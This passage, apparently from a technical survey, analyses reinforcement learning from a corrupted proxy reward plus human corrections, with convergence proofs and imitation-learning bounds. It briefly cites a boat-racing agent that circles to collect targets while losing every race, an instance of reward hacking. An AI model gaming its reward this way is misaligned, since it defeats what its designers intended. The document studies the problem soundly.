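Let M and m_0 be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m_0. The agent loses M − G in the original world and (t − m_0) − (t − G) = G − m_0 in the mirror world. These losses add up to M − m_0, the most that any policy could lose in the original world, so at least one of them is at least (M − m_0)/2. If every true reward and every corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst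 policy.

Human behaviour has the same problem if we assume nothing about the human. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a combination of a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A labeller who marks "wait" may care about other drivers, or may want them to brake hard and be consistently bad at achieving it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't identify the reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation that is about as simple. Adding a labeller to a proxy reward therefore provides no guarantee unless we assume something about how the labeller or the proxy relates to the true reward.

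### What kinds of information help

The most direct remedy is to check some true outcomes. In the two-action example, a single reliable observation of the true reward for b would settle the question. Everitt and colleagues use the term *safe states* for states in which the observed reward is known to be correct, such as when the agent is back in the laboratory. If the agent can learn the reward of every other state from a safe one, for instance because a supervisor there evaluates recorded situations, it can learn the whole true reward. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) similarly found that, in its setting of evaluating AI-generated outputs, estimates based on preferences alone do not converge to the right answer, so some ground-truth labels are necessary.

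Another remedy is to observe each state's reward through several sources. If there are more than 2q sources and at most q of them are corrupt, a majority vote gives the true reward. One proxy and one labeller are therefore not enough. If either may be wrong, then q = 1 and the vote needs at least three sources, with at most one of them wrong about any given state.

A learner that experiences true rewards can also use them to test whether its adviser deserves trust. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that can do this by comparing the real outcomes of its own actions with those of an expert. An agent that receives only a proxy reward can't make this comparison because it doesn't observe true rewards.

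A guarantee needs more than a limit on the number of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with at most two corrupt states where even an agent that knew about the possible corruption settled in a bad state and lost almost the maximum. Their *quantilising* agent can reduce the loss by picking at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the highest. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, it loses at most about 0.06 per step on average, where the maximum is 1. But this bound also requires that high-reward states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses, which is not true of a car on a motorway, for example.

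### Assumptions that link the signals to the true reward

**Bounded reward error.** The simplest assumption is that the proxy is never far from the true reward:

|r̃(s, a) − r*(s, a)| ≤ η for every pair (s, a) in a stated set

In the two-action example, a must be the better action if η is below 1/2. In the lorry example, η is 2, the size of the missing penalty for making another driver brake. Everitt and colleagues point out that their examples of corrupted rewards violate this assumption for any small η. In one, a boat-racing agent circled to hit the same targets repeatedly, earning a high score while losing every race. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The assumption is more plausible if the stated set leaves out the states where a labeller corrects the agent. The scale of the rewards also matters,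 because a proxy that is exactly twice the true reward has a large η but the same best policy.

**Correlation.** Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the two rewards tend to rise and fall together in familiar situations. They take the states and actions that some base policy π_0 visits, such as ordinary human driving, and assume

E[ (r̃ − r̃_mean)/sd(r̃) · (r* − r*_mean)/sd(r*) ] = ρ > 0

The average, the means and the standard deviations (sd) are computed over those visits, with later visits discounted. If π_0 picks each action half the time in the two-action example, the correlation is 1 in the world where the proxy is right and −1 in the world where the labeller is right, so the assumption rules out the second world. But if the base drivers never cut in, the proxy in the lorry example correlates perfectly with the true reward despite its error of 2. The assumption does not limit the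 proxy's error on behaviour that π_0 never shows, and an agent that optimises the proxy may well find such behaviour. Theorems can be proved from either the bounded-error or the correlation assumption if further conditions hold.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead link the proxy to the situations in which its designer tested it:

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp( β · true return of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment )

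A larger β means a more competent designer. Under this assumption, a proxy designed on roads without fast traffic in the left lane provides little information about cutting in, and a learner that accounts for this can treat the manoeuvre as risky.

**Bounded labeller shortfall.** The corresponding assumption for the labeller is

max over a of Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π^L(s)) ≤ κ for every labelled state s

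where Q* is the value under the true reward with the best possible behaviour afterwards. (If π^L is random, the bound has to hold for every action the labeller might name.) In the lorry example, κ is 0 for a labeller who marks "wait" and 1.1 for one who marks "cut in". Any κ below 1 settles the two-action example in the labeller's favour. The assumption does not cover unlabelled states.

A weaker version requires only that the marked action is better than the one the agent took, Q*(s, a^L) > Q*(s, a). With two actions, that identifies the best one, but with the 18 actions of an Atari game, any of the other 16 could be better still.

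Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues model the probability that a person prefers one run to another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first run's true return minus the second's. In this model, a run whose return is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, so the frequency of mistakes shows how much the two runs differ in return. A labeller who marks the same action every time doesn't provide this information.

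**Errors in different states.** Jiang and colleagues' expectation that the two signals fail in different places also has a formal version. Let E_proxy be the set of states where the action the proxy favours is not the best under the true reward, and E_L the set where the labeller's action is not the best. The assumption is then

E_proxy ∩ E_L = ∅

This assumption does not guarantee a good result. Exactly one signal is wrong in each world of the two-action example, so both worlds satisfy the assumption and the worst-case loss is still 1/2. The learner can rely on the signals when they agree, but it has no way to determine which to follow when they disagree.

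Knowing only the error rates is of limited help. Suppose that every state has two actions, the labeller is wrong in 5% of states and the proxy in 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 14% of states. If the learner follows the more reliable labeller in those states, it is wrong in 5% of all states, the same as if it had ignored the proxy. To do better than the labeller in states that have both signals, the learner needs information about where each one is reliable. The proxy can still help in states without labels.

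*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies a similar conflict between two learned rewards, each a weighted sum of features. It proposes that the learner keep every combination that takes each weight from one source or the other, if each weight may be wrong independently. Three disputed weights give eight candidate rewards. The agent can then avoid irreversible actions and ask for clarification, but the more candidates it keeps, the less guidance it has on what to do now.

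**Worst mistakes first.** This assumption concerns the labelling rule. In each segment, the labeller marks the step t with the largest

Q*(s_t, π^L(s_t)) − Q*(s_t, a_t)

Then no unmarked step in the segment has a larger gap than the marked one, although the learner doesn't observe the size of that gap. Jiang and colleagues' simulated labellers follow this rule with their own Q-values in place of Q*, so they correct the step with the largest gap under those Q-values.

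Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use a threshold instead. Their simulated expert intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95, if

Q_ref(s, π^L(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

and with a low probability otherwise. Q_ref represents the expert's judgement, and π^L how the expert would act. Keeping them separate allows for people who recognise mistakes that they could not correct well themselves. In a simulated task in which a robot hand turns a pen, very weak experts who intervened by this rule trained agents to an average score of 64, compared with 28 when they intervened at random. The agents learned only to avoid interventions, so the timing alone was informative. Results got worse as Q_ref became less accurate, so the assumption is only as good as the labeller's judgement of what counts as a bad mistake.

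### Random mistakes and consistent ones

More labels can correct some errors but not others. Suppose a labeller chooses between two actions and each label is independently right 70% of the time. The majority of 100 labels is then wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If the labeller is biased and each label is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, which is worse than using a single label. This may be one reason extra labels from poor Atari players sometimes made ICoPro worse.

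More labels from a fixed labeller only give the learner a more accurate picture of π^L, including its bias. A bound in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) also contains an error that more data cannot remove. It applies to several agents that learn from a data set of m samples, a share ε of which may be corrupt, and leaving out the other factors it has the form

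gap ≤ c_1 · ε + c_2/√m

More data shrinks only the second term.

Hiring more labellers helps if they make different mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which training would pass on to the model.

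## Does training on the combined loss converge?

Training on the combined loss converges in a simplified version of the method, where the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the labels never change, and each round minimises the combined loss exactly. ICoPro meets none of these conditions, but the simple case shows which parts of the method could prevent convergence, and how a learner can converge to a bad policy even when every label is correct. The proof below is a short derivation, not a published theorem.

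### A table with fixed labels

Each round has two steps. The learner first uses the current table and the proxy reward to compute a Bellman target y(s, a) for every state and action. It then chooses the new values in each labelled state to minimise

sum over a of [ Q(s, a) − y(s, a) ]² + λ · { max over a of [ Q(s, a) + l(a^L, a) ] − Q(s, a^L) }

The squared errors pull the values towards the targets, the margin loss pulls them towards the label, and λ sets the weight of the label. In an unlabelled state only the squared errors remain, so the new values equal the targets. ICoPro's training similarly keeps its target network frozen during each pass through the data.

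Calculus gives the minimum in four operations:

1. Add the margin C to the target of every action except the labelled one.
2. Add λ/2 to the target of the labelled action.
3. Cut the highest of these numbers down to a common level, chosen so that the cuts add up to λ/2.
4. Subtract C again from every action except the labelled one.

For example, suppose the targets are 2 for action a and 0.8 for action b, the label is b, C is 0.5 and λ is 1. The first two operations give 2.5 for a and 1.3 for b. The third cuts a by 0.5 to 2.0, which is still above b, so b stays at 1.3. The fourth leaves a at 1.5 and b at 1.3.

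The margin loss therefore only adds constants to the targets or, where it reduces several actions to the same value, replaces their targets with their average minus a constant. So raising one target never lowers any of the new values, and raising all the targets in a state by ε raises all the new values by exactly ε.

These properties imply that the margin step never increases the largest difference between two tables. Suppose two tables of targets differ by at most ε. If we raise every target in the second table by ε, each is at least as high as its counterpart in the first, so the values the margin step produces from the second table are at least as high as those it produces from the first. Raising the targets increased the second table's values by exactly ε, so without that increase, no value from the first table exceeds its counterpart from the second by more than ε. The same argument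 works with the tables swapped.

The Bellman step reduces the largest difference between two tables to at most γ times its previous size, and the margin step doesn't increase it. A full round is therefore a contraction by γ. The learner converges to the same limit from any starting table, and its error falls at least as fast as it does without labels. This result holds for every λ and every C. It also holds if two labels in a state conflict or if some squared errors have more weight than others, because the Bellman step still shrinks the difference by γ and the margin step still doesn't increase it.

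Gordon (1995) set a precedent for this approach in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, which proved convergence for learners that estimate a value from nearby examples. The proof treats the approximation step as a mapping and depends on whether that mapping expands or contracts differences between its inputs.

A further assumption is that someone has tried every action in a labelled state, since an untried action has no target. ICoPro records only the action that the labeller rejected. If nobody has tried the labelled action, no squared error limits its value, and any sufficiently high value makes the margin loss zero. In the lorry example, the value of waiting could be 9.05, 20 or 1,000, so exact minimisation no longer determines the new table.

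### Convergence to the wrong policy

In the following problem, the agent can stop in state s0 and collect a reward of 1, or go on to state s1, where it chooses between a and b.

| State | Action | True reward | Proxy reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | stop | 1 | 1 | end |
| s0 | go | 0 | 0 | s1 |
| s1 | a | 0.5 | 2 | end |
| s1 | b | 1 | 0.8 | end |

With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth at most 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward, so the best policy stops. The proxy badly overrates a. The labeller notices this and correctly marks b in s1, but gives no label in s0.

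The values in s1 converge after one round and those in s0 after two. If C is 0.5 and all squared errors have equal weight, the limits are:

| λ | Q(s1, a) | Q(s1, b) | Q(s0, go) | Policy | True value from s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | go, a | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.35 | go, a | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.395 | go, b | 0.9 |
| 1.7 or more | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.485 | go, b | 0.9 |

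For λ up to 1.7, Q(a) is 2 − λ/2 and Q(b) is 0.8 + λ/2. At 1.7 the labelled action's value exceeds the other's by the full margin, and increasing λ further changes nothing. The label reduces the loss from 0.55 to 0.1 once λ passes 1.2, but no λ produces the best policy. The larger of the two values in s1 never falls below 1.4, so the learner always estimates the value of continuing to be at least 1.26 and never stops.

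A different margin would not help either. With equal weights, the margin loss raises b by as much as it lowers a, so the two values always add to 2.8 and the larger is at least 1.4. The loss corrects the order of the actions in s1 by moving some of a's inflated value to b. The Bellman step then passes that inflated value back to s0.

### Turning labels into rules

The learner could instead treat the label as binding and let a labelled state pass back only the value of its labelled action:

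(T_L Q)(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + γ · E[ V_L(s′) ]

If s′ has a label, V_L(s′) is Q(s′, a^L). Otherwise, it is the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′. In the example, V_L(s1) is 0.8, so continuing is worth 0.72 and the agent correctly stops. If it does reach s1, it takes b.

This restricted Bellman operator is also a contraction. The proof for the ordinary operator still works, with one extra case. At a labelled next state, we compare two single entries instead of two maxima, and these also differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries.

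The operator is the ordinary Bellman operator for an environment in which each labelled state allows only the labelled action. Its limit gives the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that obey every label. Gordon similarly observed that his approximate algorithms for one environment are exact algorithms for another.

The margin loss differs from this rule even when λ is very large. Both make the agent choose b in s1, but the margin loss passes back 1.65 and the rule passes back 0.8.

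The rule makes the agent follow a wrong label as strictly as a correct one. If the labeller had marked a, going on would appear to be worth 1.8 and the agent would lose 0.55, as it does with the proxy alone. The rule also requires the proxy to be roughly right about the labelled action. If the proxy gave b more than 1.11, the agent would also go on, even though the label is correct. The learner still needs to try the labelled action to find out its proxy reward.

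### Why pseudo-labels break the argument

The derivation assumed fixed labels. Pseudo-labels depend on the learner's own earlier values, and this can create more than one limit.

Take a single state with two actions. Action 1 has a proxy reward of 1.0, action 2 has 0.9, and both end the run. There is no human label. In each round, the learner marks whichever action the earlier network preferred and applies the margin loss with C = 0.5 and weight 0.2. The loss then raises the marked action by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1:

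| Earlier network preferred | New value of action 1 | New value of action 2 | New preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | Action 1 |
| Action 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Action 2 |

Both preferences are self-confirming, so the learner always keeps the one it started with. More experience can't correct that preference, because the learner already knows both proxy rewards exactly.

An example with two earlier networks shows where the proof fails. One has values of 1.00 and 0.99 for two actions, and the other has 0.99 and 1.00. The largest difference between the networks grows from 0.01 to 0.2 after one round, a factor of 20. This happens because the pseudo-label jumps from one action to the other when the earlier values cross, and a contraction cannot have such a jump.

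In this example, a preference locks in whenever the pseudo-label's weight exceeds the gap between the two proxy rewards. If the gap were 0.3, the learner would switch to action 1 in the first round. Pseudo-labels therefore matter most when the proxy rewards are close. With several states, the preferences in one state also affect the targets in another, and the contraction argument no longer rules out endless switching.

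Jiang and colleagues wanted some of this inertia to steady training, but it also makes the starting point important. When a propagation phase consists of a single pass, all its pseudo-labels come from the network produced by the finetune phase. When there are two passes, the pseudo-labels in the second come from a network that has already trained on the first. The finetune phase can therefore determine which limit the learner reaches. This is consistent with the finding that pseudo-labels did harm in Hero when that phase was omitted.

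### From a table to a neural network

A network shares its parameters between states, so the fitting step may enlarge differences.

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives an example with two states, one action and no rewards, so every correct value is 0. A single parameter θ sets the value estimates to θ for the first state and −10θ for the second. Both states lead to the second, and 99% of the data come from the first.

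Suppose θ starts at 1 and γ is 0.9. The second state's estimate is −10, so the Bellman target for both states is −9. The best weighted fit to these targets is θ = −8.01/1.99, or about −4. This brings the estimate closer to its target in the first state, which supplies nearly all the data, but it moves the second state's estimate from −10 to about 40. Both targets are now about 36, and the next fit gives a θ of about 16. Each round multiplies θ by about −4, so the estimates grow in magnitude without limit even though each round minimises its squared error exactly.

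In this example, a learner that takes small steps towards the targets does better, and with a step size of 0.1 it reaches θ = 0 immediately. But in Lee and Lim's second example, exact fitting multiplies the error by 0.9 in each round and converges, while taking small steps multiplies it by −4 and diverges. Neither way of minimising the loss is therefore guaranteed to converge. Lee and Lim also point out that with shared parameters there may be no limit, or more than one.

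van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, examine the conditions that make this kind of divergence possible. The *deadly triad* consists of function approximation, such as a neural network, *bootstrapping*, which means updating one estimate from another, and *off-policy* learning, which means training on data from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about. ICoPro combines all three. The third arises partly because it replays old transitions, which it collected with a mixture of earlier policies.

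A classic example shows how training on off-policy data can diverge. Two states have the estimates w and 2w, all rewards are 0, and the first state leads to the second. If the learner updates only the first state, each update changes w in proportion to 2γw − w, or (2γ − 1)w. At γ = 0.9 that is 0.8w, so every update moves w further from 0. An agent that followed its own policy would spend more time in the second state, and updates there would pull w back toward 0.

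In the same example, a target network delays the growth of w, but w still diverges. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) studied target networks as a remedy in theory, but only for linear approximation, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features.

In practice, complete divergence seems to be rare. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With ordinary Q-learning, 61% of the runs produced estimates above that limit. The estimates often passed a million, but they usually fell back below 100, and they did not grow without limit in any run.

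Target networks and longer multi-step targets each made unrealistic values less common. ICoPro uses both, which may be why it trained well. Larger networks made unrealistic values more common, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a larger network should behave more like a lookup table. None of these runs included a margin loss or human labels, so they are only indirect evidence about ICoPro.

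Existing proofs cover less than the experiments do. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that if a learner chooses its actions in a particular randomised way, values stored in a table converge to the correct ones. For the same kind of learner with linear approximation, it proves only that the average squared size of the weights falls to within a bounded range. That rules out runaway growth, but the estimates could keep moving within the range for ever.

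Some theorems guarantee convergence for neural networks as network size grows to infinity. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) points out that these results do not imply convergence for a network of practical size.

*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) approximates how one training step changes all the Q-values and examines when that step is a contraction. The resulting algorithm trained stably on simulated control tasks without a target network. A similar analysis of ICoPro would have to include the margin loss, because a label in one state also changes the network's estimates in others.

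### Data and labels that keep changing

Training the table on ICoPro's data would also have trouble converging, because the data depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the table.

This matters even in the two-state example, where all squared errors had equal weight. In a replay store, an action that the agent takes more often appears more often and so carries more weight. Suppose the margin loss is strong enough to put b ahead of a by the full 0.5. The result then depends on the mix of data in s1:

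| Share of a and b in the data | Q(s1, a) | Q(s1, b) | Q(s0, go) | Choice in s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% a, 1% b | 1.98 | 2.48 | 2.23 | go |
| 50% each | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.49 | go |
| 1% a, 99% b | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.74 | stop |

The value of the action with less data moves further, because fewer squared errors penalize the change. Soon after the first label, nearly all the data come from the action the labeller rejected. The learner then inflates the value of b to 2.48 and overrates s1 even more than it did without the label. If the agent then collects mostly records of b, the same loss gives nearly the same answer as the binding rule, and the agent stops. The table converges for any fixed mix of data, but the mix in a replay store changes as the policy changes, so the limit moves during training.

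For the n-step loss, *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) explains that updates contract the error by γⁿ or faster, but toward a biased limit, if the learner doesn't correct for the agent's actions in between. At γ = 0.9 and n = 20, one round multiplies the error by at most about 0.12, so the learner reaches its limit much sooner. But that limit partly reflects the agent's old behaviour and in general can be arbitrarily low.

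ICoPro adds the one-step and n-step losses. If values are stored in a table and the data come from a fixed policy, minimising the sum moves each value to the average of its two targets. Each round then multiplies the distance to the limit by at most (0.9 + 0.12)/2 = 0.51. So training still converges with the n-step loss in this setting, but to a compromise between the best behaviour and the recorded one. When the agent's policy changes, the n-step targets change too.

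New labels also move the limit. With equal weights, a new label of weight λ changes any value by at most λ/2 in one round. Each later round shrinks differences by a factor of γ, so the label can move the limit by at most λ/(2(1 − γ)), which is 5λ at γ = 0.9. Once new labels stop arriving, a table of values would converge as before. But in ICoPro's driving runs, labels kept arriving until training ended, and the states that got them depended on where the agent had driven.

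The separate finetune phase also complicates a convergence proof, because how much it changes the values depends on the network it starts from. A proof for the full method would have to cover the whole cycle of phases as well as the combined loss.

### Minimising a single objective

According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the root cause of divergence is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. Each round has its own loss, whose targets come from the previous round. An obvious alternative is to minimise a single objective for the whole problem.

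Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, did this for a fixed set of transitions and a fixed set of expert actions. Their objective is

J(Q) = average of [ (TQ)(s, a) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · (average margin loss on the expert's actions)

The first term is the *Bellman residual*, the amount by which a Bellman update would change the table. It resembles ICoPro's one-step loss but uses no frozen copy of Q, so the same Q appears on both sides and training can adjust either side. Only the correct table has a residual of zero everywhere, and a small residual guarantees that the estimates are close to correct for the reward in use. But the objective is hard to minimise for three reasons.

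First, the loss is not *convex*, so the average of two good solutions can be a bad one, and a learner that only takes steps that lower the loss may get stuck at a bad solution. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward, its own value is fixed at 9, and it leads to a state with two further actions. At γ = 0.9, the residual is zero if the better of those two is worth 10. The values (10, 0) and (0, 10) both achieve this, but their average, (5, 5), gives a squared residual of (4.5 − 9)² = 20.25.

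Second, the maximum has a kink where two actions tie, so the objective has no gradient there. Piot and colleagues handled both problems with *boosting*, which builds the Q-function step by step as a weighted sum of simple decision trees (30 in their experiments). This is a practical way to search for a good solution, but it does not guarantee the best one.

Third, the estimate from samples is biased. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. Its correct value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But each recorded transition shows only one outcome, with a target of 0 or 9, so the measured squared error is 20.25 even when the estimate is exactly right. Piot and colleagues proved that, as the data grow, the sampled objective approaches the true residual plus

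γ² · (average variance of the next state's best value)

More data does not remove the second term, but the learner can reduce it by making the two next states look more alike than they are. The term disappears if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. For other environments, a version of the loss that averages over similar transitions converges to the true residual under certain smoothness conditions.

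In Piot and colleagues' experiments on randomly generated problems, the two versions performed equally well. On a three-lane driving problem with 729 states, both clearly outperformed APID, the earlier method that adds expert examples to policy iteration. However, the expert was optimal for the reward the learner observed, and Piot and colleagues rely on this in arguing that the expert's actions and the Bellman residual are compatible. They left a theoretical analysis of the algorithm for later.

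When the reward is only a proxy, compatibility fails. The s0/s1 example is deterministic, so the sampling bias is zero. With equal weights, the minimum of this single objective is the same table that the round-by-round method reached, because the value of "go" can match its target perfectly and the conflict in s1 has the same solution as before. As a result, the learner still goes on when it should stop.

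### Learning the reward and the policy together

*Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for a method that combines human demonstrations and pairwise preferences in one training process. The learner has no proxy reward and learns a reward with parameters θ from the human data. The main application is language models, where an action is the next piece of text.

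The method has two levels. The upper level looks for the θ that maximises

L(θ) = w_1 · (fit of the policy π_θ to the demonstrations) + (fit of the reward to the preferences)

At the lower level, π_θ is the policy that maximizes the reward θ minus a penalty for moving away from an initial policy. Solving the lower level completely after every change in θ would be very slow, so the algorithm improves the policy once, changes θ a little, and repeats.

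The proof deals with a learner that has to follow a moving target, a problem that also arises with ICoPro's growing label set. Li and colleagues use a *soft* Bellman operator, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth average that gives higher values much more weight. If every Q-value in a table rises by ε, this average rises by ε, and it never falls when a single value rises. These two properties, which also made the margin step safe, make the soft operator a contraction by γ.

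Each policy step multiplies the gap between the current Q-values and the optimal ones for the current reward by γ. Each reward step can widen the gap again by an amount proportional to the step size. If γ is 0.9 and every reward step adds at most 0.01, the gap eventually settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 or less. A smaller step size lowers this bound.

Li and colleagues choose a step size that shrinks with the planned number of rounds K. With the best choice, two quantities fall in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many rounds halve the bound:

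- the largest difference in log-probability, over all states and actions, between the learned policy and the best policy for the current reward
- the squared gradient of L(θ), which measures how steeply the objective still slopes

Both results are averages over all K rounds. The first means that the policy keeps up with the changing reward, and the second means that training approaches *stationary points*, where small changes in θ no longer improve the objective. Such a point may be only a local optimum, and the theorem does not show that θ itself settles to a single value. The theorem also does not involve the true reward.

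The assumptions are also demanding. The learned reward must change smoothly with θ, and under any policy the agent's distribution over states must converge quickly. The proof requires an exact policy update in every round, calculated from the exact soft Q-values of the current policy. In practice, the method approximates this step with a standard algorithm.

The theorem does not carry over to ICoPro. Li and colleagues' proof relies on the policy changing gradually, but ICoPro chooses the action with the highest Q-value and also uses that action as its pseudo-label, so a small change in Q-values can switch both. In the two-action example above, a difference of 0.01 was enough to reverse the pseudo-label. A proof in the same style would need a softer form of pseudo-label.

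Convergence to a stationary point also does not correct errors in the human data. Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of joint training with an example of two equally good responses. Each response appears in 50 of 100 demonstrations, and ten comparisons favour the first by six to four. Standard training in separate stages chooses the first response 60% of the time. The joint method pools the data and chooses it 56 times in 110, or 51%, which is much closer to the correct 50%. This works because both kinds of data reflect the same true preferences. If a shared bias had led the demonstrators to choose the first response 80 times, pooling would give 86 in 110, or 78%.

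## What is guaranteed when the learner relies on the human alone?

A learner that ignores the proxy reward and only imitates the labeller can at best match the labeller. Imitation learning researchers call the labeller an *expert*, although most of their theorems hold for bad labellers as well as good ones. The strength of the guarantee depends largely on which states are labelled.

### Why small errors can compound

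Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the actions in recordings of the expert. Suppose a cloned driver departs from the expert's action in 1% of the states the expert visits, and a drive lasts T = 100 steps. Suppose also that the first error takes the car off the road, into states that no recording covers, and it never returns. The chance that the car has left the road by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summed over 100 steps, this gives an average of 37 steps off the road, compared with one lost step if each error affected only the step where it occurred.

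Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let C(π) be the expected total cost of a policy over T steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the expert's states. Then

C(π̂) ≤ C(π^L) + T²ε

The bound contains T² because the learner makes about Tε errors and each can add cost on up to T steps. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound limits the extra cost to 100. No drive can cost more than 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

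The quadratic growth does occur when error rates are small. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. With an error rate of 1% on correct inputs, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

### Labels from the learner's own states

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects expert labels for the states the learner visits. In the first round, the expert drives and the learner trains on the recording. In each later round, the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner visited, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. If the car drifts towards the verge in one round, the next round's training data include the expert's labels for steering back.

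The guarantee depends on a number u, the most extra cost that a single departure from the expert's action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, then

C(π̂) ≤ C(π^L) + uTε

To prove this, we let the expert take over for the last step of the learner's run, then the last two steps, and so on until the expert controls the whole run. Each change affects the cost only if the learner and the expert disagree at the newly replaced step, and then by at most u. There are T changes and the average chance of disagreement is ε, so the total difference is at most uTε.

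| Method, with T = 100 and ε = 1% | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 |
| DAgger, if an error costs one step (u = 1) | 1 |
| DAgger, if recovery costs five steps (u = 5) | 5 |
| DAgger, if recovery is impossible (u = 100) | 100 |

DAgger therefore helps only where the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

Training must also achieve a low error rate even though the states change every round. Ross and colleagues show that, for suitable losses, retraining on all the data is a *no-regret* procedure, meaning that the average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one of the trained policies must therefore do nearly that well in the states it visits. With unlimited data per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, its extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the average loss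 of the best single policy over all N rounds.

ICoPro's corrections also come from states the learner visits, but DAgger's theorem doesn't apply to ICoPro. The theorem depends on the error rate over all the states the agent visits. DAgger's expert labels every one of these states, while ICoPro's labeller covers at most 1% of them and may pick the worst mistakes, so the finetune phase's 98% match on the labelled states doesn't give that error rate.

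### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. Their result is consistent with the earlier bound because that bound takes the error rate per step as given, whereas they analyse how many complete recordings the learner needs. A long recording is more likely to expose a bad policy.

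In the simplest case, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner picks a policy that matches every recording. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert at least once in a fraction p of drives. It matches n independent recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). With a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, we can be 99% sure that no candidate with p above 1.84% matches them all. Each drive with a departure loses at most 100, so the learned policy's average loss is at most 1.84. The older bound would give 184 for an error rate of 1.84% per step.

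For a class of |Π| candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and R, Foster and colleagues obtain a loss proportional to R · log|Π|/n. If R grows with the length of the drive, the loss grows linearly with it. They also prove that an expert who answers queries during training cannot improve on this result in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the loss when total reward was rescaled, which fits the theory.

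The result has several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy.
- It must use the same policy at every step. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns, and queries during training can help.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert's actions vary at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in some problems, though not where recovery from errors is cheap.

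The basic requirement is complete expert runs, which corrections don't provide. ICoPro's labels are isolated state-action pairs from the agent's own driving, so an agent that matches all of them may still stray from the expert's path.

### Weighing mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that only minimises disagreement may drive off the cliff.

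Their method, AggreVaTe, learns from the cost of each action:

1. The current policy drives until a randomly chosen step.
2. The learner tries an action there.
3. The expert takes over for the rest of the run, and the learner records the total cost from the tried action onwards.
4. The learner trains a policy to choose actions with low recorded costs, using the data from all rounds.

As the number of rounds grows, the extra cost over the expert falls to at most Tε_class, where ε_class is the average cost per decision that the learner's best available policy adds compared with the lowest-cost action. If that policy errs in 1% of decisions over T = 100 steps, the bound is 0.1 when each error costs 0.1 and 50 when each error costs 50. DAgger's bound would be 50 in both cases if a mistake costing 50 is possible at some step.

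Corrective actions are not enough for AggreVaTe, which needs the expert to finish the run after the tried action and somebody to measure how well the rest of the run went.

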